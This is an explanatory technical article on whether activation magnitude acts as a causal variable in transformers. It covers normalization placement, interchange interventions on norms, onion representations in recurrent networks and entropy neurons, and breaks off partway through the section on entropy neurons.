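# Activation magnitude as a causal variable in transformers

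## Norm, direction and normalization in a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. For each token of its input (a word or a piece of one), it holds a list of numbers called an activation vector, usually a few thousand numbers long. It revises this vector layer by layer and uses the final version to predict the next token. The vector has a direction and a length. The length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal numbers represent, have mostly studied directions. They have a good reason to, because a transformer rescales the vector to a standard length before nearly every computation.

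A vector's length can carry information even though every block of the network reads a normalized vector. This is partly because the network normalizes a copy and keeps the original, so whatever the network adds next affects a long vector differently from a short one. How much information length can carry depends on exactly what the normalization removes and on which of several quantities "magnitude" refers to.

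### The residual stream and its blocks

The vector at a token position starts as an embedding, a row of learned numbers that the model looks up for that token. After that, the model only adds to the vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole architecture in terms of this stream. Each layer contains two blocks, each of which computes a vector from the stream and adds it back. That added vector is the block's write. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has a stream 4,096 numbers wide and 32 layers, so it adds 64 writes to each embedding before making its prediction.

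Attention blocks carry information between positions. For the current position the block computes a vector called a query, and for that position and every earlier one it computes a key and a value. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and the block writes the weighted sum of the values after one more linear map. (In practice several such "heads" run side by side and the block adds up their results.)

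Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. They multiply the position's vector by a matrix and pass each resulting number through a nonlinear function. Each output of that function is the activation of one neuron, and it multiplies that neuron's output vector, which is the same for every text. A neuron with activation 3 therefore adds three times its output vector to the block's output.

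After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the stream vector into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Multiplying all logits by the same positive number keeps their ranking but changes the model's confidence. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of 67%; with logits of 4, 2 and 0, it has 87%. The norm of the last residual stream vector doesn't set the model's confidence, because the vector is normalized once more before the unembedding. Without that normalization, the norm would set the confidence (ignoring any bias term in the unembedding).

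Where the normalizations sit matters a good deal. The original transformer of 2017 used a placement known as post-norm, which normalizes the stream itself after each addition. The usual design today is pre-norm, which normalizes only the copy that a block reads. With f for a block and N for the normalization, the two updates are:

post-norm: x ← N(x + f(x))
pre-norm: x ← x + f(N(x))

Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, gave the standard argument for moving from post-norm to pre-norm. They showed that post-norm produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, so engineers had to begin with a tiny learning rate and raise it slowly. Pre-norm models trained well without this warm-up. *Transforming Rank* (2026) treats pre-norm as the current standard architecture.

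Post-norm resets the residual stream to a standard length after every block. Pre-norm never resets it, so the stream accumulates each block's output. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), the hidden states of pre-norm models can grow exponentially over the layers. Peri-LN, a newer placement, normalizes both the input and the output of each block and yields more regular magnitudes.

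### What normalization removes

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation that transformers later adopted. In the form that current software uses, it is

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b

Here μ is the mean of the d numbers in x, σ² is their variance, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gain g and the bias b are learned vectors, the same for every token. The small constant ε prevents division by zero and has a default value of 10⁻⁵ (Riechers, 2024, *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*).

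Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that the division does the useful work and that subtracting the mean is dispensable. Their variant, with the epsilon that implementations add, is

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d + ε)

RMSNorm matched LayerNorm's quality on the tasks tested and cut running time by 7% to 64%. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) describes it as the dominant normalization in modern language models, and *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists the LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families among the models that use it. In both formulas, the denominator is the normalization scale.

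Ignoring epsilon, RMSNorm and LayerNorm are scale invariant: multiplying the input by any positive number leaves the output unchanged, because the normalization scale is multiplied by the same number. For example, let x = (1, 5, 7), with no gain or bias. The mean square is (1 + 25 + 49)/3 = 25, so RMSNorm's normalization scale is 5 and its output is (0.2, 1, 1.4). Doubling the input to (2, 10, 14) doubles the scale to 10, which gives the same output. For x, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 4.33 and divides by the standard deviation of 2.49, returning about (−1.34, 0.27, 1.07). Its output is also the same for the doubled input, since the mean and standard deviation both double.

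Epsilon makes LayerNorm's scale invariance slightly inexact. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the two LayerNorm outputs differ by less than one part in a million. If the vector is shrunk to (0.001, 0.005, 0.007), however, the variance falls below epsilon and the output has only 62% of its usual length. Most real activations are far larger than this. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) reports an average norm of about 12 across the layers of Llama-3-8B. At that norm and a width of 4,096, an epsilon of 10⁻⁵ shortens the normalized vector by roughly 0.014%. The effect is somewhat larger in early layers, where the vectors are shorter.

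*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (Brody, Alon and Yahav, 2023) derives a simple geometric description of LayerNorm. Subtracting the mean projects the vector onto the plane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1). Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the projected vector a norm of √d, so every input lands on a sphere of radius √d inside that plane. In three dimensions the sphere is a circle, and the output (−1.34, 0.27, 1.07) lies on it, since its entries sum to zero and their squares sum to three. Riechers adds that the gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid and the bias shifts it. RMSNorm skips the projection, so its normalized vectors can lie anywhere on the full sphere.

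LayerNorm discards each vector's mean and length, while RMSNorm discards only the length. In practice the difference is small. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that, before any normalization, the residual stream was almost perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1) in all but GPT-2 XL. The average angle was 90.0 degrees in Llama-3-8B and 101 degrees in GPT-2 XL. A random vector with thousands of entries would also be nearly perpendicular to that direction, so this need not reflect anything the models learned.

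The same measurements show that normalization removes most of the differences in length between vectors. In GPT-2 XL, the residual stream vectors had an average norm of 237, and the longest reached 7,186, about thirty times the average. After the normalization before the attention blocks, the average was 21 and the maximum was 37. The gain and bias cannot restore the original lengths because they are the same for every token.

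Normalization also changes a vector's direction. Gupta and colleagues found angles of 11 to 49 degrees between a stream vector and its normalized copy, depending on the model. Dividing a vector by a single number doesn't change its direction, so in the RMSNorm models the whole rotation comes from the gain, which scales some entries more than others.

If the output is scale-invariant, so that lengthening x does not change it, the gradient passed back through the normalization has no component along x. *Transforming Rank* uses this fact to compare placements of the normalization. In a pre-norm model, the residual connection around the block still carries that component back.

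Discarding length can also help a model. Attention scores are dot products, and Brody and colleagues point out that a vector strictly inside the convex hull of the others (the smallest convex region that contains them) cannot have the highest dot product with any query. A short vector among long ones easily ends up there, but no vector can once all of them lie on one sphere. In a four-layer language model with a stream only eight numbers wide, 32% to 51% of the vectors in each layer were unselectable in this sense without the scaling step, compared with none when it was kept. The researchers expect the problem to fade in wide models, where few vectors fall inside the hull even without scaling.

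### Features as directions

Much of interpretability rests on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network represents a feature, meaning some property of the input such as "this text is in French", as a direction in activation space, and represents the strength of the feature by how far the activation vector extends along that direction. On this view an activation is a weighted sum,

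x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

with a unit vector fᵢ for each feature and a coefficient cᵢ for its strength. The hypothesis is what licenses researchers to train a linear classifier on activations and treat its weights as "the direction for French", or to add a multiple of that direction in order to change what the model writes.

The hypothesis gives a meaning to each coefficient but not to the norm of x. If the feature directions are perpendicular, the squared norm is the sum of the squared coefficients, so it rises when any feature gets stronger but doesn't identify which one. The hypothesis also leaves open whether the strength of a feature is cᵢ itself or cᵢ relative to the rest of the vector. These differ in a pre-norm model, where a coefficient of 6 in a vector of norm 10 reaches the next block at twice the size of a coefficient of 6 in a vector of norm 20. The hypothesis is therefore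 compatible with length mattering a great deal or not at all.

Deciding between those beliefs requires experiments on running models, which commonly use three methods. Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset, and measures how the output changes. Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output shifts toward that of the first run. Mediation analysis splits the effect of such a change into the part that passes through a chosen intermediate quantity and the part that doesn't, usually by making the change while holding that quantity at its old value.

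The three-number vector shows why mediation matters. Suppose the last write to (1, 5, 7) was (0, 0, 6). Ablating it leaves (1, 5, 1), whose RMSNorm scale is 3, and the normalized vector goes from (0.2, 1, 1.4) to about (0.33, 1.67, 0.33). The first two numbers rise by two thirds even though the write added nothing to them. Holding the scale at 5 gives (0.2, 1, 0.2), which restores the first two numbers, so their change came entirely through the normalization scale. Ordinary ablation and patching mix a write's direct effect with its effect through the scale, because removing or replacing a write nearly always changes both the norm and the direction of the stream.

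### Four quantities called magnitude

Papers use "magnitude" for at least four different things, and a result about one of them often fails to carry over to another.

Scale invariance concerns the norm of the whole residual-stream vector. Changing only the norm multiplies every entry by the same number, which, epsilon aside, does not affect the output of any single block that reads a normalized copy. The post *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* applies this to feed-forward blocks (MLP layers), concluding that only the direction of a stream vector affects their output. A feed-forward block with piecewise linear neurons divides its input space into regions and applies a different linear rule in each. Without normalization, a vector could cross from one region into another just by growing longer. Normalization prevents this by mapping all vectors along one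 ray from the origin to the same point.

The coefficient along one feature direction is different from the norm of the whole vector, as a reader's comment under that post points out. The post's argument covers a vector that consists of a single direction. Real stream vectors combine many directions, so raising one coefficient turns the whole vector and may well move it into another region. An experimenter who adds a direction "with greater magnitude" therefore changes the stream's direction as well as its norm. Neuron activations are also magnitudes of this kind, since each is a coefficient on a fixed output vector.

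A third usage refers to the value in one channel, that is, one coordinate of the stream. Raising the last entry of (1, 5, 7) to 70 increases the norm from 8.7 to 70.2, but it also changes the direction greatly, and RMSNorm now returns about (0.02, 0.12, 1.73). *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) explains why theory gave little reason to expect single channels to stand out. Blocks read from the stream and write to it through arbitrary matrices, so one could rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to match and obtain the same function with entirely different coordinates. Such a rotation changes the channel values while preserving every norm. Elhage and colleagues applied one to a trained model with 200 million parameters and a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain, and the loss barely changed. Yet trained models contain channels with values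 up to 20 times larger than those in any other, a phenomenon now studied as massive activations. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attribute it to the Adam optimizer, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size separately for each stored weight.

Then there is the length of a query or a key inside an attention head. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, write the attention score as a product,

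score = ‖q‖ · ‖k‖ · cos θ / √d_h

where θ is the angle between query and key and d_h is the width of the head. A longer query multiplies all the scores at its position and so sharpens the attention weights, just as doubling the logits sharpened the prediction above. A longer key amplifies one token's scores for every query that meets it. To test whether models use this, Tao and colleagues shuffled key lengths between sequences, at the same position, and left the key directions alone. In a standard model with 190 million parameters the loss rose by 0.188. In a model with QK-Norm, an extra normalization of queries and keys that OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 use, it rose by 0.00012.

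That is good evidence that a small standard model relies on key lengths, but it is weaker evidence about the stream than it may seem. In a pre-norm model, a key is a linear function of the normalized vector, so its length depends on the stream's direction at that token, and two stream vectors that differ only in norm produce the same key.

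## When the norm of an activation counts as a cause

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes magnitude in pre-norm models as "close to free" in the forward pass. That is accurate for the next block, whose output doesn't depend on the scale of its input, but magnitude still affects later blocks because the same update changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

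A norm-only intervention changes a vector's norm but keeps its direction, and it can change a prediction. The norm can matter in three ways, each depending on the ratio between the norm and another quantity.

### How length matters despite normalization

Suppose an experimenter multiplies the stream vector x at one position by α. The next block reads N(αx), which equals N(x), so it writes the same vector w as before. The stream then holds

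αx + w = α(x + w/α)

The block after that normalizes this sum, which cancels the outer α, so the block receives the same input as if the experimenter had left x alone and divided w by α. The same holds for every later block, and the final normalization removes the last α. Attention from other positions uses only the normalized copy of this one, so those positions also receive the same input in both cases. Up to epsilon, multiplying the stream at a position by α is therefore equivalent to dividing every later write at that position by α.

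For example, adding a write of (0, 5) to a state of (10, 0) gives (10, 5), which points 26.6 degrees away from the original state. If the state is first doubled to (20, 0), the same write turns it by only 14.0 degrees, as a write of (0, 2.5) would have turned the original. The following blocks then read a state with a different direction, so their writes may change too.

This relative weight matters even when nobody intervenes. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) considers a stream to which each block adds an independent random vector of norm 1. Such vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their squared norms add up, and after L writes the stream has a norm of about √L. After 64 writes, the number in Llama-2-7B, the norm would be about 8. A new write would need a similar norm to overwrite what is there, and a write of norm 1 would turn the stream by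 about 7 degrees. The paper offers this as the reason the writes of trained models grow with depth.

Layers' contributions don't always grow as fast as the residual stream. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the norm of each layer's contribution relative to the stream in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio drops sharply near the middle of the network, and later layers change the stream much less, except for the last few. Rescaling the stream in the second half of that model should have a smaller effect than rescaling it early on, because the remaining contributions are already small relative to the stream.

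Length also matters through dilution. Let n be a vector perpendicular to x. RMSNorm gives x + n the same total length as it gives x, so the part along x has to shrink to make room for n. It shrinks by the factor

‖x‖ / √(‖x‖² + ‖n‖²)

Every feature coefficient in x shrinks by this factor, even if no later matrix reads n. The coefficients shrink by 0.5% if n is a tenth as long as x, 29% if the two are equally long, and 68% if n is three times as long. In a block that reads the diluted vector, a query may be shorter, which flattens the attention weights, or a neuron may no longer reach its threshold. Just before the unembedding, dilution shrinks the logits, which is how some final-layer neurons lower a model's confidence. Researchers who edit activations by adding a direction also cause dilution, usually unintentionally.

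If n is not perpendicular to x, the factor is ‖x‖/‖x + n‖, which can exceed one, as it did when the write (0, 0, 6) was removed from (1, 5, 7).

Scale invariance supports the view that a whole activation vector can grow very large without much change to the next block's computation. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* extends this view to single coordinates, which scale invariance does not support. If one coordinate is three times as large as the combined norm of the others, normalization shrinks the others to 32% of the size they would have without that coordinate. The next block's output can stay much the same only if its weights already allow for this dilution.

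The last way requires a component that has the same size for every input. Write the stream vector as x = c·u + r, where u is a fixed unit vector, c is a constant and r is everything else. Leaving out the constant factor √d, the normalized vector has a component of

c / ‖x‖

along u. A later neuron whose input weights point along u therefore receives a number that falls as the norm rises. The fixed component serves as a gauge, and later layers can read the reciprocal of the norm from it with a linear map. With c = 3 and a remainder of length 4, the norm is 5 and the gauge shows 0.6. If the remainder grows to 40, the gauge shows 0.075.

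Such a gauge doesn't register a pure rescaling of x, since α multiplies c as well. It registers the rescaling only if the network adds the fixed component afterwards. GPT-2's blocks can do this because each has an output bias, a learned vector that it adds at every token. When a block adds c·u to a rescaled vector αx perpendicular to u, the next block reads c/√(α²‖x‖² + c²), which depends on α.

The same relation holds when experimenters add a fixed vector. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the final RMSNorm divides a vector added just before it by the root mean square of the state, which was about 36. A vector of 500 units therefore reaches the unembedding as roughly 14 units. If the state were half as long, it would be nearly 28. Very large added vectors also raise the root mean square, so their effect levels off.

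Relative weight compares x with the later writes, dilution compares x with n, and the gauge compares c with the whole vector. Rescaling the entire stream just before the final normalization changes neither these ratios nor the logits. A claim that "the norm" affects the output is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which ratio changes and which later computation depends on it. If a norm-only intervention at that point changes the logits by more than epsilon can explain, the experiment's code is wrong.

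### Swapping the norm between two inputs

Multiplying an activation by an arbitrary α shows whether the model is sensitive to the activation's norm, but not whether the norm carries any particular information. To test that, researchers use an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching. They run the model on a base input and replace one internal quantity with the value it had on a source input. If the quantity represents a certain property, the model should behave as though the base input had the source's value of that property.

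For the norm, the intervention combines the source's length with the base's direction:

x_base ← ‖x_source‖ · x_base / ‖x_base‖

If the base vector is (6, 8), with norm 10, and the source vector is (0, 20), with norm 20, swapping in the source's norm gives (12, 16). The source vector's direction does not affect the result. By the equivalence above, this swap has the same effect as halving every later write at that position.

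Most interchange interventions swap a linear subspace instead. They choose a set of directions, replace the base vector's components along them with the source's and leave the other components alone. With P for the projection onto the subspace, the edited vector is

x_base + P(x_source − x_base)

No choice of P can reproduce the norm swap. Suppose the base and source have equal norms and opposite directions, such as (10, 0) and (−10, 0). A norm swap leaves the base unchanged, so P must map their difference, (20, 0), to zero. The same holds for every direction, so P maps everything to zero and its subspace contains only the zero vector. Swapping that subspace changes nothing, even when the two norms differ. The proof assumes that activations can point in any direction. If nearly all the variation in norm comes from a single channel, swapping that channel will roughly transfer the norm, but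 it will also change the vector's direction.

Searches restricted to linear subspaces can therefore miss a variable stored in the norm. To find a variable, researchers usually have to learn an alignment map, which is a function from activations to candidate variables. In distributed alignment search, a standard method, an optimizer finds a rotation of the activation space after which certain coordinates correspond to the variable. A more flexible map allows a wider search, but a successful match may then come from the map rather than the model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map may be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. In their experiments with a flexible learned map, language models with random, untrained weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on a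 grammatical task that they could not perform.

The norm avoids this problem because it is a fixed function with no learned parameters, so there is no alignment map to overfit. Researchers still choose the layer and token position, and one who tries 32 layers and reports the best has run a search. That search is much smaller than fitting a matrix of several million numbers, and a second set of inputs is enough to check its result.

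### When a swap is evidence for a causal variable

For the norm to count as a causal variable, it should vary with some content, and swapping it should change behavior as we would expect from changing that content. The effect should also be specific to that content, and the edited activations should stay close to those the model produces without intervention.

The easiest condition to check is that the norm varies with content, and it fails for several common concepts. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Classifiers given only the activation's direction did about as well as those given the full vector, while those given only its norm stayed near chance.

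But a linear classifier on one number is only a threshold, so it can miss other patterns. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the states behind refusals had norms of 1,636 ± 89, those behind correct answers 1,665 ± 312, and those behind wrong answers 1,627 ± 184. The averages hardly differ, but the refusal norms are much more tightly clustered. No threshold would pick out the refusals, but a narrow band around 1,636 would do somewhat better.

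Variation in the norm is also not enough to make it a cause. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms vary much more in Gemma than in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen, but they caution that this doesn't show whether the norm encodes anything. A difference in norm may be a by-product of what the model wrote earlier. If the difference arises just before the final normalization, it cannot affect the next token, even if it closely tracks the content.

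To test the prediction, a researcher has to state in advance what swapping norms should do. Suppose the norm encodes a token's position in the text. Giving a token at position 10 the norm of one at position 400 should then make the model behave as though the token were near position 400, and the reverse swap should have the reverse effect. Swapping norms between tokens at the same position in two texts should do very little. A rise in the loss alone would not count as a success, since almost any disturbance raises it.

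Extreme changes to the norm damage most predictions, whatever the norm encodes. Stretching a vector a thousandfold makes all later writes negligible, so the logits approach those the unembedding would give for the current direction. Shrinking it almost to zero leaves little besides the later writes. To test specificity, it is therefore useful to compare the rescaling with other disturbances of similar size, such as norms taken at random from unrelated inputs. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) uses a rotation that moves the vector by the same distance as the rescaling. If rescaling changes behavior that depends on the proposed content but little else, that is much stronger evidence than a general loss of quality.

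The natural-range condition guards against reactions that never occur in ordinary use. Grant, Han and colleagues showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that common interventions often push activations outside the distribution the model normally produces. They call a divergence harmless if it lies in directions that don't affect behavior, and pernicious if it activates otherwise dormant pathways. By these definitions, rescaling just before the final normalization is harmless at any size, but rescaling earlier may not be, because it changes the directions that later blocks receive.

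A swapped norm is natural in that a real input produced it, but it may be paired with a direction that never has that norm. In GPT-2 XL, giving a vector of average length the norm of the longest one would divide all later writes by about thirty. Researchers can reduce this risk by pairing similar tokens and reporting the resulting values of α. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* similarly reports the size of its added vectors relative to the norm of each state. Vectors of 500 units stayed below 40% of the norm, while those of 2,000 to 3,000 units were about 1.9 times the norm.

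If norms are naturally very concentrated, all permissible values of α are close to one. This narrow range limits how much information the norm can carry, though a small difference could still matter if the later layers were sensitive enough to it.

### Onion representations in recurrent networks

The clearest case of a network that stores information by magnitude comes from outside transformers. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied gated recurrent units, or GRUs, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps its memory in a single state vector. At each step, a learned gate controls how much of each entry to keep and how much new information to add. The state passes from step to step without normalization.

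Csordás and colleagues trained networks to repeat a sequence. Each network received up to nine random symbols from a set of 30, then a marker, and had to reproduce the symbols in order, with each of its outputs fed back as the next input. The networks had states of 48 to 1,024 numbers and were trained on a million sequences. All the networks largely solved the task.

The researchers first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence. They learned a rotation of the state and an assignment of the rotated coordinates to positions. They then swapped the coordinates for some positions between two sequences and checked whether the network reproduced the intended mixture. When this failed for smaller networks, they looked for subspaces that held pairs of neighboring symbols. That also failed in the two smallest sizes.

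In a large network, groups of gates closed sharply at different times, which froze a different part of the state for each position. In a network of size 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each new symbol entered the same space at a smaller scale than the one before. This is called an onion representation because the symbols lie in layers of decreasing size.

A toy version, also by Csordás and colleagues, makes the mechanism explicit. It multiplies the first symbol's vector by 1, the second by 0.4, the third by 0.16 and so on, and adds them up. Let symbol A be (1, 0) and symbol B be (0, 1). The sequence A, B, A becomes

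(1, 0) + 0.4·(0, 1) + 0.16·(1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4)

To read the sequence back, the network outputs the symbol with the largest coefficient, which is A, and subtracts A at scale 1. That leaves (0.16, 0.4), so the network outputs B next. Subtracting B at scale 0.4 leaves (0.16, 0), which gives the final A. The method works whenever the ratio between successive scales is below 0.5, because the scales of all later symbols then add up to less than the current symbol's scale. With a ratio of 0.4, they add up to at most two thirds of it.

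To test whether trained GRUs work in this way, the researchers designed an intervention to replace one symbol with another at position j. It adds the difference between the two symbols' vectors, multiplied by a scale that depends on j:

h ← h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old), with s_j = g·γʲ + β·j + b

An optimizer learned the symbol vectors e and the four scaling vectors g, γ, β and b, while the GRU stayed fixed. The figures below are averages over five training runs. An intervention counts as a success only if the network reproduces the whole intended sequence.

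| State size | Task accuracy | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled symbol vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

At sizes 48 and 64, only the magnitude-based intervention works. Fixing γ and β at 1, which removes the exponential scaling, lowered the intervention's accuracy at size 64 from 87% to 21%. The result also meets the other conditions fairly well. Scale varies with position, the prediction is exact, and the edit has to leave the remaining symbols intact. The edited state is meant to encode an ordinary sequence, so it should lie near states the network normally produces.

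The last column shows that the magnitude-based intervention also works in large networks that have a separate subspace for each position, so its success alone can't establish an onion code. Unlike the norm, the intervention has learned parameters, about 2,200 of them at size 64. Csordás and colleagues suggest that its scaling vectors can imitate the sharp gates of the large networks closely enough for the intervention to work.

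A control experiment removes much of this doubt. The researchers trained GRUs that did not receive their own outputs while reproducing the sequence. Without that feedback, it is hard for a network to remove one layer at a time. At size 64, these networks stored pairs of symbols in linear subspaces. The subspace intervention succeeded 95% of the time, and the magnitude-based one only 41%. So the linear method can find subspaces in a network this small, and the magnitude-based method doesn't fit every solution equally well.

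Separate decoding experiments support the same conclusion. In the original networks of size 64, a linear classifier recovered the full sequence from the final state 1% of the time, and a nonlinear classifier that predicted all positions at once did so 4% of the time. A decoder that subtracted each symbol before reading the next reached 97%. The onion code also needs only 30 directions, used at nine scales, while giving each of 30 symbols its own direction at each of nine positions would take 270 directions in a 64-dimensional space.

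Onion representations are evidence that networks can use magnitude, but that magnitude is a coefficient along a symbol's direction, not the norm of the whole state. Replacing a symbol usually changes the state's direction as well as its length. In the toy model, normalizing the state even preserves the order of the symbols, because (1.16, 0.4) and any multiple of it have the same ratio between their entries. Overall length matters only when the network subtracts. Doubling the state to (2.32, 0.8) and then subtracting A at scale 1 leaves (1.32, 0.8), so the next output is A when it should be B. This happens because doubling the state halves the relative weight of the subtraction.

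A GRU can use magnitude more freely than a pre-norm transformer because it doesn't normalize its state. Its gates and output layer receive the state at its actual size, so they can respond directly to a coefficient of 0.4. A pre-norm transformer block receives 0.4 divided by the normalization scale, which depends on everything else in the stream. To recover the absolute size, the transformer would need a component of known size for comparison. Csordás and colleagues' result shows that training can produce a magnitude code when absolute sizes are available at every step, but it doesn't show that training would do so in a transformer.

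### Candidates in transformers

Csordás and colleagues had reasons to think onion codes could arise in transformers too, but they did not test any transformers. Large language models have to fit very many features into a comparatively small residual stream, which creates a similar pressure to reuse directions. But a transformer doesn't have to compress a whole sequence into one vector, because attention can look up each earlier token separately. The contents of an onion code can also be read only in order, which suits repetition better than most language tasks. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) includes the GRU result among the counterexamples to the claim that networks represent all features as directions. Its table of evidence has circular and spiral representations in transformers, but its only onion representation is in GRUs.

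The closest transformer analogue involves a token's position in a text. Most transformers receive this information explicitly, through position embeddings or a similar device. Models without one still learn to predict text well if each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, proposed that these models get position information from activation magnitude.

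Chi and colleagues analyzed a model with random weights and random inputs. Its attention weights are almost uniform, so the attention block's output at position m is roughly the average of m independent random vectors. The variance of that average falls as 1/m, so the output gets shorter as the text goes on. The difference between neighboring positions also shrinks. The variance halves between positions 1 and 2 but falls by only 0.2% between positions 511 and 512. Chi and colleagues use this to explain why late positions are harder for classifiers to tell apart.

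They also recognized that LayerNorm might erase the signal, and showed why it does not. The token's own embedding has about the same variance, σ², at every position, while the attention write has variance d²σ⁴/m. LayerNorm divides their sum by

√(σ² + d²σ⁴/m)

so the normalized embedding is small early in the text and larger later on. With the paper's values, a width of 768 and σ = 0.02, the embedding supplies about 6% of the normalized vector's length at position 1 and 83% at position 512. (These shares don't add up to 100% with those of the attention write, because perpendicular lengths combine by their squares.) The position is thus available as a ratio between two parts of the stream, as dilution requires. It isn't a ready-made gauge, however, since the embedding points in a different direction for each token. Chi and colleagues used a small nonlinear classifier to read the position.

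Training weakens the pattern. In a model trained on web text, variance in the lowest layer still fell with position much as the theory predicts, but higher layers departed from the prediction. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, trained six-layer models without positional encodings on four tasks that require position information, such as adding numbers and reversing strings of digits. They compared norms with another possible signal of position, the angle between token vectors. Tokens at neighboring positions average almost the same set of earlier tokens, so their vectors should point in similar directions.

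The angles tracked position. After the first layer, the nearer of two tokens had the more similar direction in 76% to 99% of comparisons in the trained models, compared with about half by chance. Norms ordered the positions well in untrained models, but in trained ones they were generally less reliable than angles, except in the first layer. In one example from the reversal task, the norms in the last layer were in the opposite order. The norm is therefore unlikely to be the main carrier of position in the trained models. The first layers might still use it, but how well norms order positions doesn't show whether the model relies on them. Swapping the norms of an early and a late token would test this directly.

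A more recent result, from a transformer that does have learned position embeddings, also favors direction over norm. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined five attention heads that write a second copy of the position information into the residual stream. These writes were 0.97 to 1.90 times the size of the original position code, large enough for their norm to vary substantially, but their norm correlated only weakly with position (at most 0.31 in absolute value). The heads encode position as a location along a smooth two-dimensional curve, in directions that the original embedding doesn't occupy, and later heads can read it there without also picking up the token's identity.

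## Entropy neurons and the final normalization

In trained transformers, the norm carries little information about position and is more likely to encode confidence. The last layers of several language models contain a few neurons that make a prediction more or less certain but rarely change which token ranks first. These neurons increase the norm of the residual stream along directions that have little direct effect on the logits, and the final normalization then shrinks the other components.

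### Large weights with little effect on the logits

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, came across these neurons in GPT-2 Medium while building a tool that draws the model's computation as a graph. The tool labels each vector with the tokens that score highest when the final LayerNorm and the unembedding are applied to it. On 100 factual prompts, each of the last six layers had at least one neuron that ranked among the 100 most active, out of 4,096, more than 85% of the time. These neurons had exceptionally long output vectors, but their scores were spread more evenly over the vocabulary than those of other neurons. Because such a neuron adds much the same vector to every input, Katz and Belinkov suggested that it acts as a constant bias, and called these neurons regularization neurons. They did not test this by intervening on the model.

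Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found the same kind of neuron using only the weights. Engineers usually train language models with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so a weight should stay large only if it lowers the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. The researchers ranked the neurons of a retrained GPT-2 Medium by weight norm. Most of the neurons with the largest norms only responded to the start of a text. The 15th largest, neuron 945 in the last layer, had the smallest logit variance of any neuron in the model.

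Logit variance measures how unevenly a neuron's output vector w affects the vocabulary:

LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of cos(u_t, w)

where u_t is the row of the unembedding for token t. A neuron that promotes "Paris" and suppresses "London" has cosines that differ between tokens. A neuron that treats all tokens alike has a variance near zero and hardly changes the prediction, because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. The cosines leave out the length of w, so a neuron can have very large weights and a tiny logit variance. Neuron 945 was puzzling because it adds a long vector to the stream right before the prediction, where no later block can use it, and the logits barely respond.

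Gurnee and colleagues guessed that the vector takes effect through the final LayerNorm. They fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values and compared it with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. At higher activations the normalization scale rose sharply, the rank of the correct token stayed about the same, and the entropy of the prediction increased. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread:

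H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

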